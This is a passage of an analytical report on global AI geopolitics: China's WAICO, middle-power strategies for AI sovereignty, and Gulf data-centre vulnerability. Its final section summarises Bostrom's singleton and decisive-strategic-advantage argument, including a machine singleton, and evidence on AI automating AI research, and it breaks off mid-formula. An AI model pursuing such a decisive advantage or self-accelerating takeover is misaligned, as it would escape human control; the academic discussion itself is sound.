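In 2026 it became unclear whether Beijing would keep encouraging these releases. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS told DigiChina that, according to media reports, some restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models might be coming. She could not tell whether officials feared that the models were dangerous or that Chinese know-how was leaking abroad. Schaefer added that frontier training costs so much that companies will want to charge for the resulting models, and that more capable models are riskier to release because nobody can recall them.

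Xi endorsed open source again in his July speech, which Schaefer read as a sign that China was not ready to give it up. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. But Xi also called for new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knew of no earlier case of Xi using the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are near the frontier.

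Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. This is probably more likely than a ban, which would give up the most popular thing China offers other countries. Companies could also quietly hold back their best models while still publishing good ones.

### WAICO

The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's attempt to build an institution around its position. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Until then, no country had formally announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

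China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives three priorities:

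- building capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and building open-source projects together
- supporting the UN's work on AI and development

The matchmaking could matter most commercially. Most members have little AI industry of their own, so the suppliers will often be Chinese.

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. Neither the ministry nor SESEC describes how the Council votes. If it works by consensus, Lesotho could block something China wants. If it works by majority, China could lose a vote, or win one over the objections of Brazil and Indonesia. China would have great influence either way, as host and by far the strongest AI power among the members.

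The 37 members that SESEC lists are:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
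| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. SESEC cites an estimate from a centre linked to the Chinese government that the 37 members account for nearly half the world's land and population, although China alone makes up more than a third of that population.

The list includes no member of the European Union or the G7, which includes Japan, and South Korea is also absent. So are India and the United Arab Emirates, though both belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. India is also one of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security grouping. The other nine issued a declaration on AI cooperation, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, and all nine are in WAICO. Thailand's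 leader came to the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on the list. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments were therefore willing to attend without joining.

Schaefer thinks the offer will appeal to developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of taking rules from institutions they did not build. She finds it more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, which did poorly, but wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is working. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa make it more than a group of American adversaries. But none of these four could help China build a frontier model, whereas Pax Silica includes the countries that make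 the machines and memory needed to build one.

WAICO is also still taking shape. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said that China was the first country to ratify it and would push to get the organisation operating. So none of the signatories had ratified the agreement for almost four months.

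Xi's most concrete promise was that China would provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years for developing countries, including those outside WAICO. Spread evenly, that is seven or eight people a year from each of the more than 130 countries usually counted as developing. That could help a small ministry, but it is too few to build a national AI industry. Xi also promised centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League. He promised 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system, which may be more useful than the seminars to countries with frequent floods.

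### WAICO and the United Nations

China presents WAICO as supporting the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. He added that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

Legally, however, WAICO is a separate body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. In 2023 Xi had supported talks within the UN on a new institution. Building one outside is quicker, because China does not need the agreement of states that would oppose it. But WAICO therefore represents only its members, which is a criticism China has often made of Western-led bodies.

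SESEC compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of principles adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. SESEC leaves open whether members will bring in different approaches or end up using Chinese standards. Any state may join, which counts in China's favour, but open membership does not determine who writes the organisation's rules.

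### Does China practise the openness it preaches?

China's own conduct departs from this position in several ways. It has restricted exports of AI technology since 2020, when it added content-recommendation algorithms to its export control list during the dispute over TikTok's American business. In January 2026 its Commerce Ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese engineers had founded and moved to Singapore, complied with Chinese export law. China has also used its control of rare earths as leverage. Beijing says its controls protect security, follow international practice and are not bans, which is nearly the same defence that American officials give of theirs.

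Foreign AI companies have little access to the Chinese market. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Under the accompanying technical standard, developers are expected to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and keep a bank of at least 500 that a model should refuse. ChatGPT and its main American rivals are not available to the public in China, partly because of the American companies' own restrictions. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and Anthropic later barred Chinese-owned companies wherever they are.

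China's reply to criticism of its AI censorship is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. Beijing says each state has the right to govern AI in its own way, and it never promised that users everywhere could ask a model anything. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points out that a Chinese regulator's 2026 initiative on AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Under that principle, China may censor its models even if Brazil chooses not to.

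The reply works less well when the models are used outside China. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with. CAISI has an obvious national interest in such a finding. Because the weights are open, users can retrain the models, as the American company Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model in early 2025 to remove the censorship, but this would be much harder for a ministry with no AI engineers.

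Costigan offers Taiwan as another test. Taiwan is developing a language model with its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid relying on Chinese models. Xi says AI should protect this kind of cultural diversity, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort. Chinese officials would answer that Taiwan is part of China and has no sovereignty to exercise. On this view, only states that Beijing recognises have the right to develop AI.

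The strongest evidence against China's position on independence is a 2020 speech by Xi, published in the party journal Qiushi, in which he called for making international production chains more dependent on China to deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. His aim was defensive, and Washington had already cut off Huawei. But such a deterrent works only if other countries cannot easily do without China, which is much the same dependence that Helberg calls "a leash".

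## The middle-power position: build, hedge or pool

Middle powers are states with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. Most of their governments agree that depending on either country puts their security and prosperity at risk, but they disagree about what to do. Some build AI capacity at home, and some hedge by keeping ties with both countries. A number of analysts want groups of countries to pool their resources. A government can do all three at once, so the disagreement is mostly about how to divide limited money and political effort.

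### The fear of dependence

In June 2026 American allies learned how quickly access to a foreign model can end. Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries could use Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). The government later lifted the order, and the damage was probably small because the models were new. A similar order would do far more harm to a country whose hospitals and banks relied on the suspended models.

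Access could shrink again even for a country that has no dispute with Washington. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that American developers worry about customers copying their models through distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs), about misuse, and about running short of computing capacity. Favouring trusted and American customers helps with all three.

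Dependence also gets harder to escape as data builds up in a supplier's systems. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, raises the most extreme concern in a podcast interview that Reed introduced on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says a dominant AI power might want another country's land or a military base there, and a country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

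### Build

The case for building is that a state can rely most on what it runs itself. Domestic capacity also keeps sensitive data under the state's own law and trains engineers who can judge foreign products. Brookings gives figures for Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, give them for India and the Gulf. Together with government announcements, they allow a rough comparison:

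| | Money committed | Public compute running or bought | Domestic models | Foreign parts still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to €10 billion of public money for "gigafactories" | JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Mistral, in France | Nvidia chips; for Mistral, also Microsoft's finance and custom |
| India | $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | 34,381 AI chips at 14 cloud providers | Models for Indian languages | Chips and much of its cloud computing |
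| Gulf states | About $30 billion for one campus near Abu Dhabi | 18,000 Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN | Falcon (UAE), ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | American chips and operators |
| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) in the 2026 budget | About 13,000 Nvidia chips, bought in 2025 | Four new notable models in the first half of 2026 | Nvidia processors, but not memory |
| Japan | Over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) by 2030, much of it for chip factories | ABCI 3.0, with about 6,100 Nvidia chips | Several, including Preferred Networks' | Nvidia chips |
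| United Kingdom | £500 million for the Sovereign AI Fund | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with about 5,400 Nvidia chips | Start-ups; Google owns London's DeepMind | Nvidia chips |

The chips belong to different generations and the budgets cover different things, so small differences mean little. But all six rely on American processors, even South Korea, which leads the world in the memory used with them.

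The announced projects are much larger than what exists. The Stargate UAE campus would have 5 gigawatts of capacity and 2.5 million Nvidia chips, about 140 times as many as HUMAIN has bought. ORF Middle East estimates that all American data centres used around 31 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, so this one campus would draw about a sixth as much. ORF adds that the Gulf's projects still depend on American chips, which Washington must license, and on the firms that operate the centres.

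Europe's plans have become smaller. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories (very large AI data centres). In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them, offering €10 billion in public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The first will probably not operate until around mid-2028. The combined €30 billion is about 5 percent of what five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

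India's spending has produced more. Its chips are already with cloud providers, which rent them to researchers and start-ups. But chips scattered across 14 providers are poorly suited to training one very large model, which requires many thousands of processors in constant, fast communication.

South Korea has made the most progress on models, and no other middle power in the table has comparable results. Its science ministry counts eight Korean entries for 2025 in Epoch AI's list of notable models, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. A listed model is not necessarily near the frontier, and Brookings says Korean models are not on par with the best.

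Japan has chosen a narrower target. Noetra, a venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. It aims to have a multimodal model around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. Its planned cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Japan could have excellent industrial AI that it cannot expand without American permission.

The British government has mostly invested in companies. Its Sovereign AI Fund, founded in April 2026, typically puts £1 million to £10 million into a start-up and offers up to a million hours of chip time. That is about 114 chips running for a year, which is useful for research but far from enough to train a frontier model.

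Building at home also harms the environment. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 chips in several countries. With evaporative cooling in the UAE, it would use 34.3 million litres of water a year, as much as 940 people each using 100 litres a day. Scaled up to 5 gigawatts under the same assumptions, it would use as much as about two million people. Immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a liquid, would cut this by 98 percent, so money and design can largely solve the water problem. Carbon is harder to avoid because a country that insists on domestic compute has to use its own grid, and the cluster would emit 35 times as much on Bangladesh's grid as on Sweden's.

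### The Iran war and the Gulf's data centres

Wealthy Gulf states seemed well placed to become AI hubs because they could offer energy, land and capital. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks knocked all three offline and disrupted banking and payments. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that some were still out of service in September.

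The UAE has since begun revising its plans for Stargate UAE because of the war, six people familiar with the project told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Iran had named the campus as a target. Instead of one campus of about ten square miles, the project would have several smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

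Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes did not end the Gulf's ambitions. He says Iran wanted to create hesitation and failed. The September reports partly support him, since the UAE is redesigning the project rather than cancelling it. But dispersed and hardened sites cost more per chip, and a single huge campus was attractive partly because it was cheap to build and run.

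Gulf data centres are also vulnerable because they reach many foreign customers through a few undersea cables, which pass through the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. Cable cuts in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud service in September 2025, before the war. Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target*, written for an Australian audience, argues that governments must treat cables, data centres and power grids as being as critical as ports and railways.

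The strikes also cast doubt on the idea that hosting a superpower's infrastructure makes a country safer. American ownership did not deter Iran, and it may have made the data centres more attractive targets. Data centres that a state built for itself would face the same drones, so the war supports spreading capacity out, perhaps across several countries, more than it supports owning it.

### Are sovereign models a waste of money?

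Many critics think middle powers are paying for second-rate copies of products they could buy. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A ministry that spends its budget on a mediocre national chatbot has less left for putting a good foreign model into its tax offices and hospitals. Free Chinese models strengthen the criticism because, as Brookings acknowledges, they weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

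Supporters of sovereign AI reply that it works like insurance. Nobody judges a fire extinguisher by how often it is used. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a cut-off, $L$ what the cut-off would cost a country with no fallback, and $s$ the share of that loss a fallback would prevent. A fallback that costs $c$ a year is then worth buying if

$$p\,s\,L>c.$$

Suppose foreign AI supports 1 percent of output in a $4 trillion economy, roughly the size of Britain's. A year without it would cost $40 billion. If there is a 5 percent chance of that each year and a domestic fallback would prevent half the loss, the fallback is worth $1 billion a year. With these illustrative numbers, a government could justify a programme on the British or Indian scale as insurance without assuming a catastrophe.

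They do not show that the country should train its own model. A government could get much of the same protection by storing good open-weight models, buying enough chips to run them and employing the engineers needed. Chips are better insurance than their American origin suggests. A supplier can switch off an online model in an afternoon, but chips already in the country usually keep working after an export ban, which takes effect slowly as the hardware ages. A national model is easier to justify where open models are poor, as they may be for a minority language, or where the armed forces will not trust weights from abroad.

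A fallback can also be valuable even if nobody ever uses it. A supplier that knows its customer has an alternative cannot threaten as much and may have to offer better terms. But this works only if the alternative is good enough for the customer to use.

### Hedge

Buying AI from both superpowers is a cheaper way to get an alternative than building one. If Washington cuts off a country that also has Chinese systems, the country loses only whatever advantage the American systems had over the Chinese ones. Hedging also lets a country delay choosing a side. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that neither superpower has clearly defined what winning the AI race would mean, because each is divided internally. A country that commits to one side now may be joining a contest whose aims will change.

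Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people, has gone furthest by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO within weeks of each other. It can appeal to both sides because it has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and it hopes WAICO will give it a voice in AI standards. ABC News reported that Kazakhstan's investment deal involving Nvidia is for a "data center valley", and that Xi met President Tokayev in July to expand cooperation under China's Belt and Road programme.

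This is ordinary Kazakh foreign policy applied to a new field. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Central Asian states as choosing different partners for different sectors and purposes, and says it is a mistake to ask which great power they will join. On that view, Kazakhstan would see no contradiction in having American chips and a seat in a Chinese-led organisation. But Washington does, as its warning about "a competing vision" made plain.

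Indonesia has been more cautious about memberships, but it has less legal freedom. It signed the WAICO agreement while still in talks about Pax Silica. Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, called AI "a neutral and non-political tool" and said the two groups were not necessarily at odds because they have different priorities, according to Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026). His reasoning is sensible up to a point, since an organisation that trains officials does not compete with one that secures mineral supplies. But the State Department's condition concerns competing visions of AI, so Washington could still object to Indonesia joining both groups even if their tasks differ.

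Indonesia also signed a trade agreement with the United States in February 2026, promising not to impose discriminatory digital taxes on American companies and to make digital trade easier. Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, adds that Indonesia must consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. WAICO is not obviously a trade pact, so signing probably did not breach the agreement. A later WAICO scheme on data or cloud services could come much closer to a breach.

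The two countries have therefore accepted different risks. Kazakhstan could lose something it already has if Washington enforces its condition. Indonesia could be refused entry to Pax Silica, but it can still offer to join in exchange for something, which Kazakhstan can no longer do. *Critical minerals vital for digital diplomacy in AI race* (Antara News, 2026) reports that Indonesia's deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, wants to use the country's minerals as leverage in AI diplomacy. Indonesia is the world's largest nickel producer, but this gives it less leverage than it seems to, because nickel matters more for steel and batteries than for AI chips, and Chinese companies own most of the country's refining.

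Hedging works only while both suppliers want the customer more than they want to exclude each other, a condition neither government controls. A small country with useful minerals may be able to hedge for years, but a country that makes chip equipment probably cannot, because the two sides are trying to keep its expertise from each other.

Some governments may choose not to hedge and instead align with one AI superpower, which Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists among its four recommended approaches. The EU seems to want both independence and alignment. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that Brussels brought forward its technology sovereignty bills and signed Pax Silica in the same month, and expects the EU to pursue both only until someone forces it to choose.

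### Pool

Pooling addresses a weakness in both building and hedging, since one country alone is too small to build at the frontier or bargain well. The most ambitious version is a jointly owned frontier developer, which Leicht estimated would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, roughly 0.4 percent of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and less than a fifth of what the five American companies are spending in 2026.

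The group could afford this, but its value for money depends on how important AI becomes. Under the earlier assumptions, insurance against a cut-off would be worth only about $8 billion a year to economies of that combined size. If AI supported 10 percent of output and the yearly chance of a cut-off were 10 percent, it would be worth about $165 billion. People who think frontier AI will soon run much of the economy can therefore reasonably consider the project cheap, while those who expect a useful but ordinary technology will find it absurd. Most of the money would also go to Nvidia, at least at first, so the group would still rely on American chips while trying to end its dependence on American models.

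Brookings proposes a narrower arrangement called "modular sovereignty", in which countries would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, compute and testing, and keep national control over applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American platforms are less entrenched. China is already formidable there. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. The coalition would therefore avoid competing on price and sell to hospitals, power grids, ports and other buyers that care who controls the system. Companies could train shared models without moving their raw data out of their plants, which matters when the partners are also competitors.

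The best part of this proposal is how it would raise money. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Committing 1 percent of that to the coalition's products would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. The contracts would also give companies revenue to borrow against. But this money already pays for other purchases, and a hospital that has to buy from the coalition may get a worse or more expensive system. WTO rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though they have security exceptions.

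Other proposals focus on bargaining. Forethought, a research group, discusses a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and the United States keeps giving them frontier AI. Washington might break the deal once its AI was powerful enough to do without them, so Forethought raises the possibility of "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. It concedes that this is far outside what governments would now discuss. An American president seems unlikely to agree to it, especially one inclined to break the deal.

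Analysts disagree about how openly to use this leverage. Caixin Global argues that Europe's power over lithography will last only if the EU uses it collectively instead of leaving it to the Netherlands. Brookings advises against using such positions to apply pressure at all, because a threat would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. For now Brookings is probably right. American rules already cover some chip equipment that other countries make with American technology, and most of the countries concerned rely on the United States for defence. The ability to retaliate may keep access open even if the allies never mention it, and an explicit threat could start a fight they would lose.

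Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks the idea that Europe should build its industrial AI around integration with American frontier labs. She predicts "further capture", because Europe would supply valuable industrial data and become still more dependent. Her objection has force if the labs can learn from that data and then sell to anyone, but less if the data stays in Europe and the customer can switch models.

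Smaller coalitions might be easier to start. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours small groups with complementary strengths, and Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* calls for countries to coordinate how they specialise. Specialisation replaces each member's dependence on a superpower with several smaller dependences on its partners. That is an improvement only if the partners are more trustworthy than the superpower or easier to replace.

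#### Who would pay and who would lead

Brookings estimates that even its narrower plan needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding instruments could supply tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but every member must agree to changes to its long-term budget, and it is due to start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028.

Leadership may be harder to secure than money. EU members compete over where data centres will go, whose companies will benefit and who will pay. Brookings notes that Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and binding orders from airlines, while Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product. To avoid repeating Gaia-X's problems, Brookings suggests starting with a few governments and companies around Noetra, giving access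 in proportion to contributions and settling major allocations by supermajority.

Starting small does not resolve the concerns Japan and South Korea have about transferring technology to each other. The United States may also object. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter that described signing Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter never mentions China, so it could cover a coalition of American allies. It is undated and the State Department may never have sent it, but Japan and South Korea would be unwise to ignore it when planning a joint project that runs on 27,500 American chips.

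### Which strategy pays in which world

The right strategy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues sort the possibilities by two variables. One is how fast frontier AI progresses. The other is the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Together they give four scenarios:

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What tends to pay |
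|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Putting cheap models to work sooner than others do |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganising companies and public services quickly, with enough compute to run open models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargaining for good access, and pooling, which has time to produce results |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Holding something the United States cannot do without |

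The paper recommends chokepoints for the last scenario and describes them as valuable in almost every scenario. The strategies in the other rows follow from the two variables. Hedging, for instance, works best when the premium is small, because the Chinese alternative is then nearly as good as the American product. It is worth much less in Chokepoint World, where American systems are far better than Chinese ones and Washington has the means and motive to restrict access to the American ones.

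The variables are connected, since progress that depends on enormous amounts of compute is likely to favour whoever has the most of it. The world can also move from one scenario to another, and in 2026 it has had features of several. The June restrictions would fit Chokepoint World, but Chinese developers were still giving away models close to the frontier.

South Korea has memory chips, large manufacturers and decent models of its own. In *Adopt for Advantage*, it should put open models into its shipyards and car factories. Its national models would add little, though they would not cost much. Its power as a memory supplier would weaken because fewer customers would be desperate for the best hardware.

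In *Transform or Die*, good models would still be easy to get, but companies and ministries would have to change faster than they usually can. South Korea would need many more chips to run the models, so the more than 260,000 that Nvidia promised the country in October 2025 would matter more than another national model. It would also need to retrain workers quickly, and a monopoly on memory chips would not help with that.

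*Tiered Access* would suit joint projects best. Washington might give allied governments better models than it sold to the public, and South Korea could use its memory-chip industry as leverage to ask for a high tier. Because the frontier would move slowly, a Korean or Korean-Japanese model released in 2028 would still be useful, and having it would make a refusal from Washington less worrying.

In *Chokepoint World* the national models would fall too far behind to catch up. Memory would then be South Korea's best leverage, because American data centres need it and Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, could not quickly replace two Korean suppliers. The leverage might not last, because advanced AI could help the United States design around the shortage. South Korea should therefore seek a firm agreement on access while memory is still scarce. It would also have to weigh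 any threat to withhold memory against its need for American troops.

Memory chips help South Korea in most of these scenarios and domestic AI models help in fewer, so if it had to cut one programme, it should probably cut the models. Most countries cannot copy this strategy, because Chatham House recommends specialisation for countries with existing industrial strengths, and a country without one may need decades to develop it. Kazakhstan or Kenya would do better to invest first in engineers and reliable electricity, which are useful in every scenario.

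### Could national programmes add up to a multipolar market?

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Katja Bego of Chatham House (2026) argues that four trends may open the AI race to more countries. Military spending pays for AI with civilian uses, technology companies are growing closer to their governments, states want sovereign systems, and investors doubt that the enormous spending on frontier models will pay off.

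Her argument about defence is partly historical. American military contracts helped create Silicon Valley, and she thinks orders from European or South Korean armed forces could help younger industries reach a useful size. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Because that figure includes American companies, it is stronger evidence of a growing market than of a shift away from the United States.

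The investment argument is stronger. Bego separates the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. If investors became unwilling to keep funding the frontier, attention would move to cheaper models that are good enough, and smaller countries could compete. In Carnegie's terms, the frontier premium would shrink. Bego acknowledges that this may not happen, because governments that consider AI vital to security may keep funding the frontier.

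Bego assumes fairly stable technical progress over a short period and leaves out artificial general intelligence, so her forecast best fits the slow scenarios. Having many suppliers would not necessarily create many centers of power. Six countries could sell rival AI systems that all run on Nvidia chips, and an American export ban would eventually hurt every one of them. Bego warns that fragmentation has drawbacks too, because states that pursue self-reliance may build incompatible systems. A middle power could then pay more for its AI and still need Washington's permission to expand it.

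## The case that AI will concentrate power in one state or a few companies

In their strategies, the middle powers all assume that several states will keep some freedom to choose. There are two arguments against this assumption. The first is that a state or company with a small lead in AI will pull so far ahead that it can dictate terms to everyone else. The second is that states are already losing power to the companies that own the models and data centres.

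### Singletons and decisive advantages

The single-winner argument takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. He saw advantages, since a singleton could end arms races, but if it went bad, no other state would be left to compete with it or set a better example.

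In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom contrasted the singleton with a multipolar outcome, in which no single agent takes over the world. His "multipolar" is much broader than the usual sense in international relations, because a world split between two superpowers would count as multipolar. Even the unipolar 1990s were far from a singleton, since Russia could still have destroyed American cities.

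The book also describes how a singleton might arise. One project gets far enough ahead to hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Applied to states today, the argument has three premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows.
2. A large enough lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The holder will use that advantage to stop others from catching up.

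### Does a small lead grow?

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

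Better models do more research, which produces better models. Whether this loop gains speed depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a standard economic model, the quality of AI software $S$ grows at the rate

$$g=L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour, $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps and $\beta$ how fast the easy discoveries run out. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so $L$ rises with $S$ and the growth rate becomes $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If $r$ stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's speed would take five weeks.

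Other obstacles may well slow progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the evidence is mixed on whether chip supply would limit progress. Training runs can take three months or more. The calculation also applies only after full automation, which has not happened. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to achieve full automation.

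The best evidence on the current speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate of the speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

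For overall AI progress to double in speed, researchers' work would have to speed up much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If they matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in software, or between four and nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, settles on about ten times because discoveries also get harder. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times. Their report supports her estimate only weakly, because programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

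AI has done less well in tests of independent research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. The two results are compatible because AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, as the British government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* (2026). So AI is probably accelerating AI research at one leading company, but the runaway loop remains a forecast.

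None of this shows that a lead grows, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and not with its rivals, who also use AI in their research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a way to think about the gap. In its model, a follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. Simplified, with $F$ for the leader's capability and $F_B$ for the follower's,

$$\dot F_B=R_B+\delta\,(F-F_B),$$

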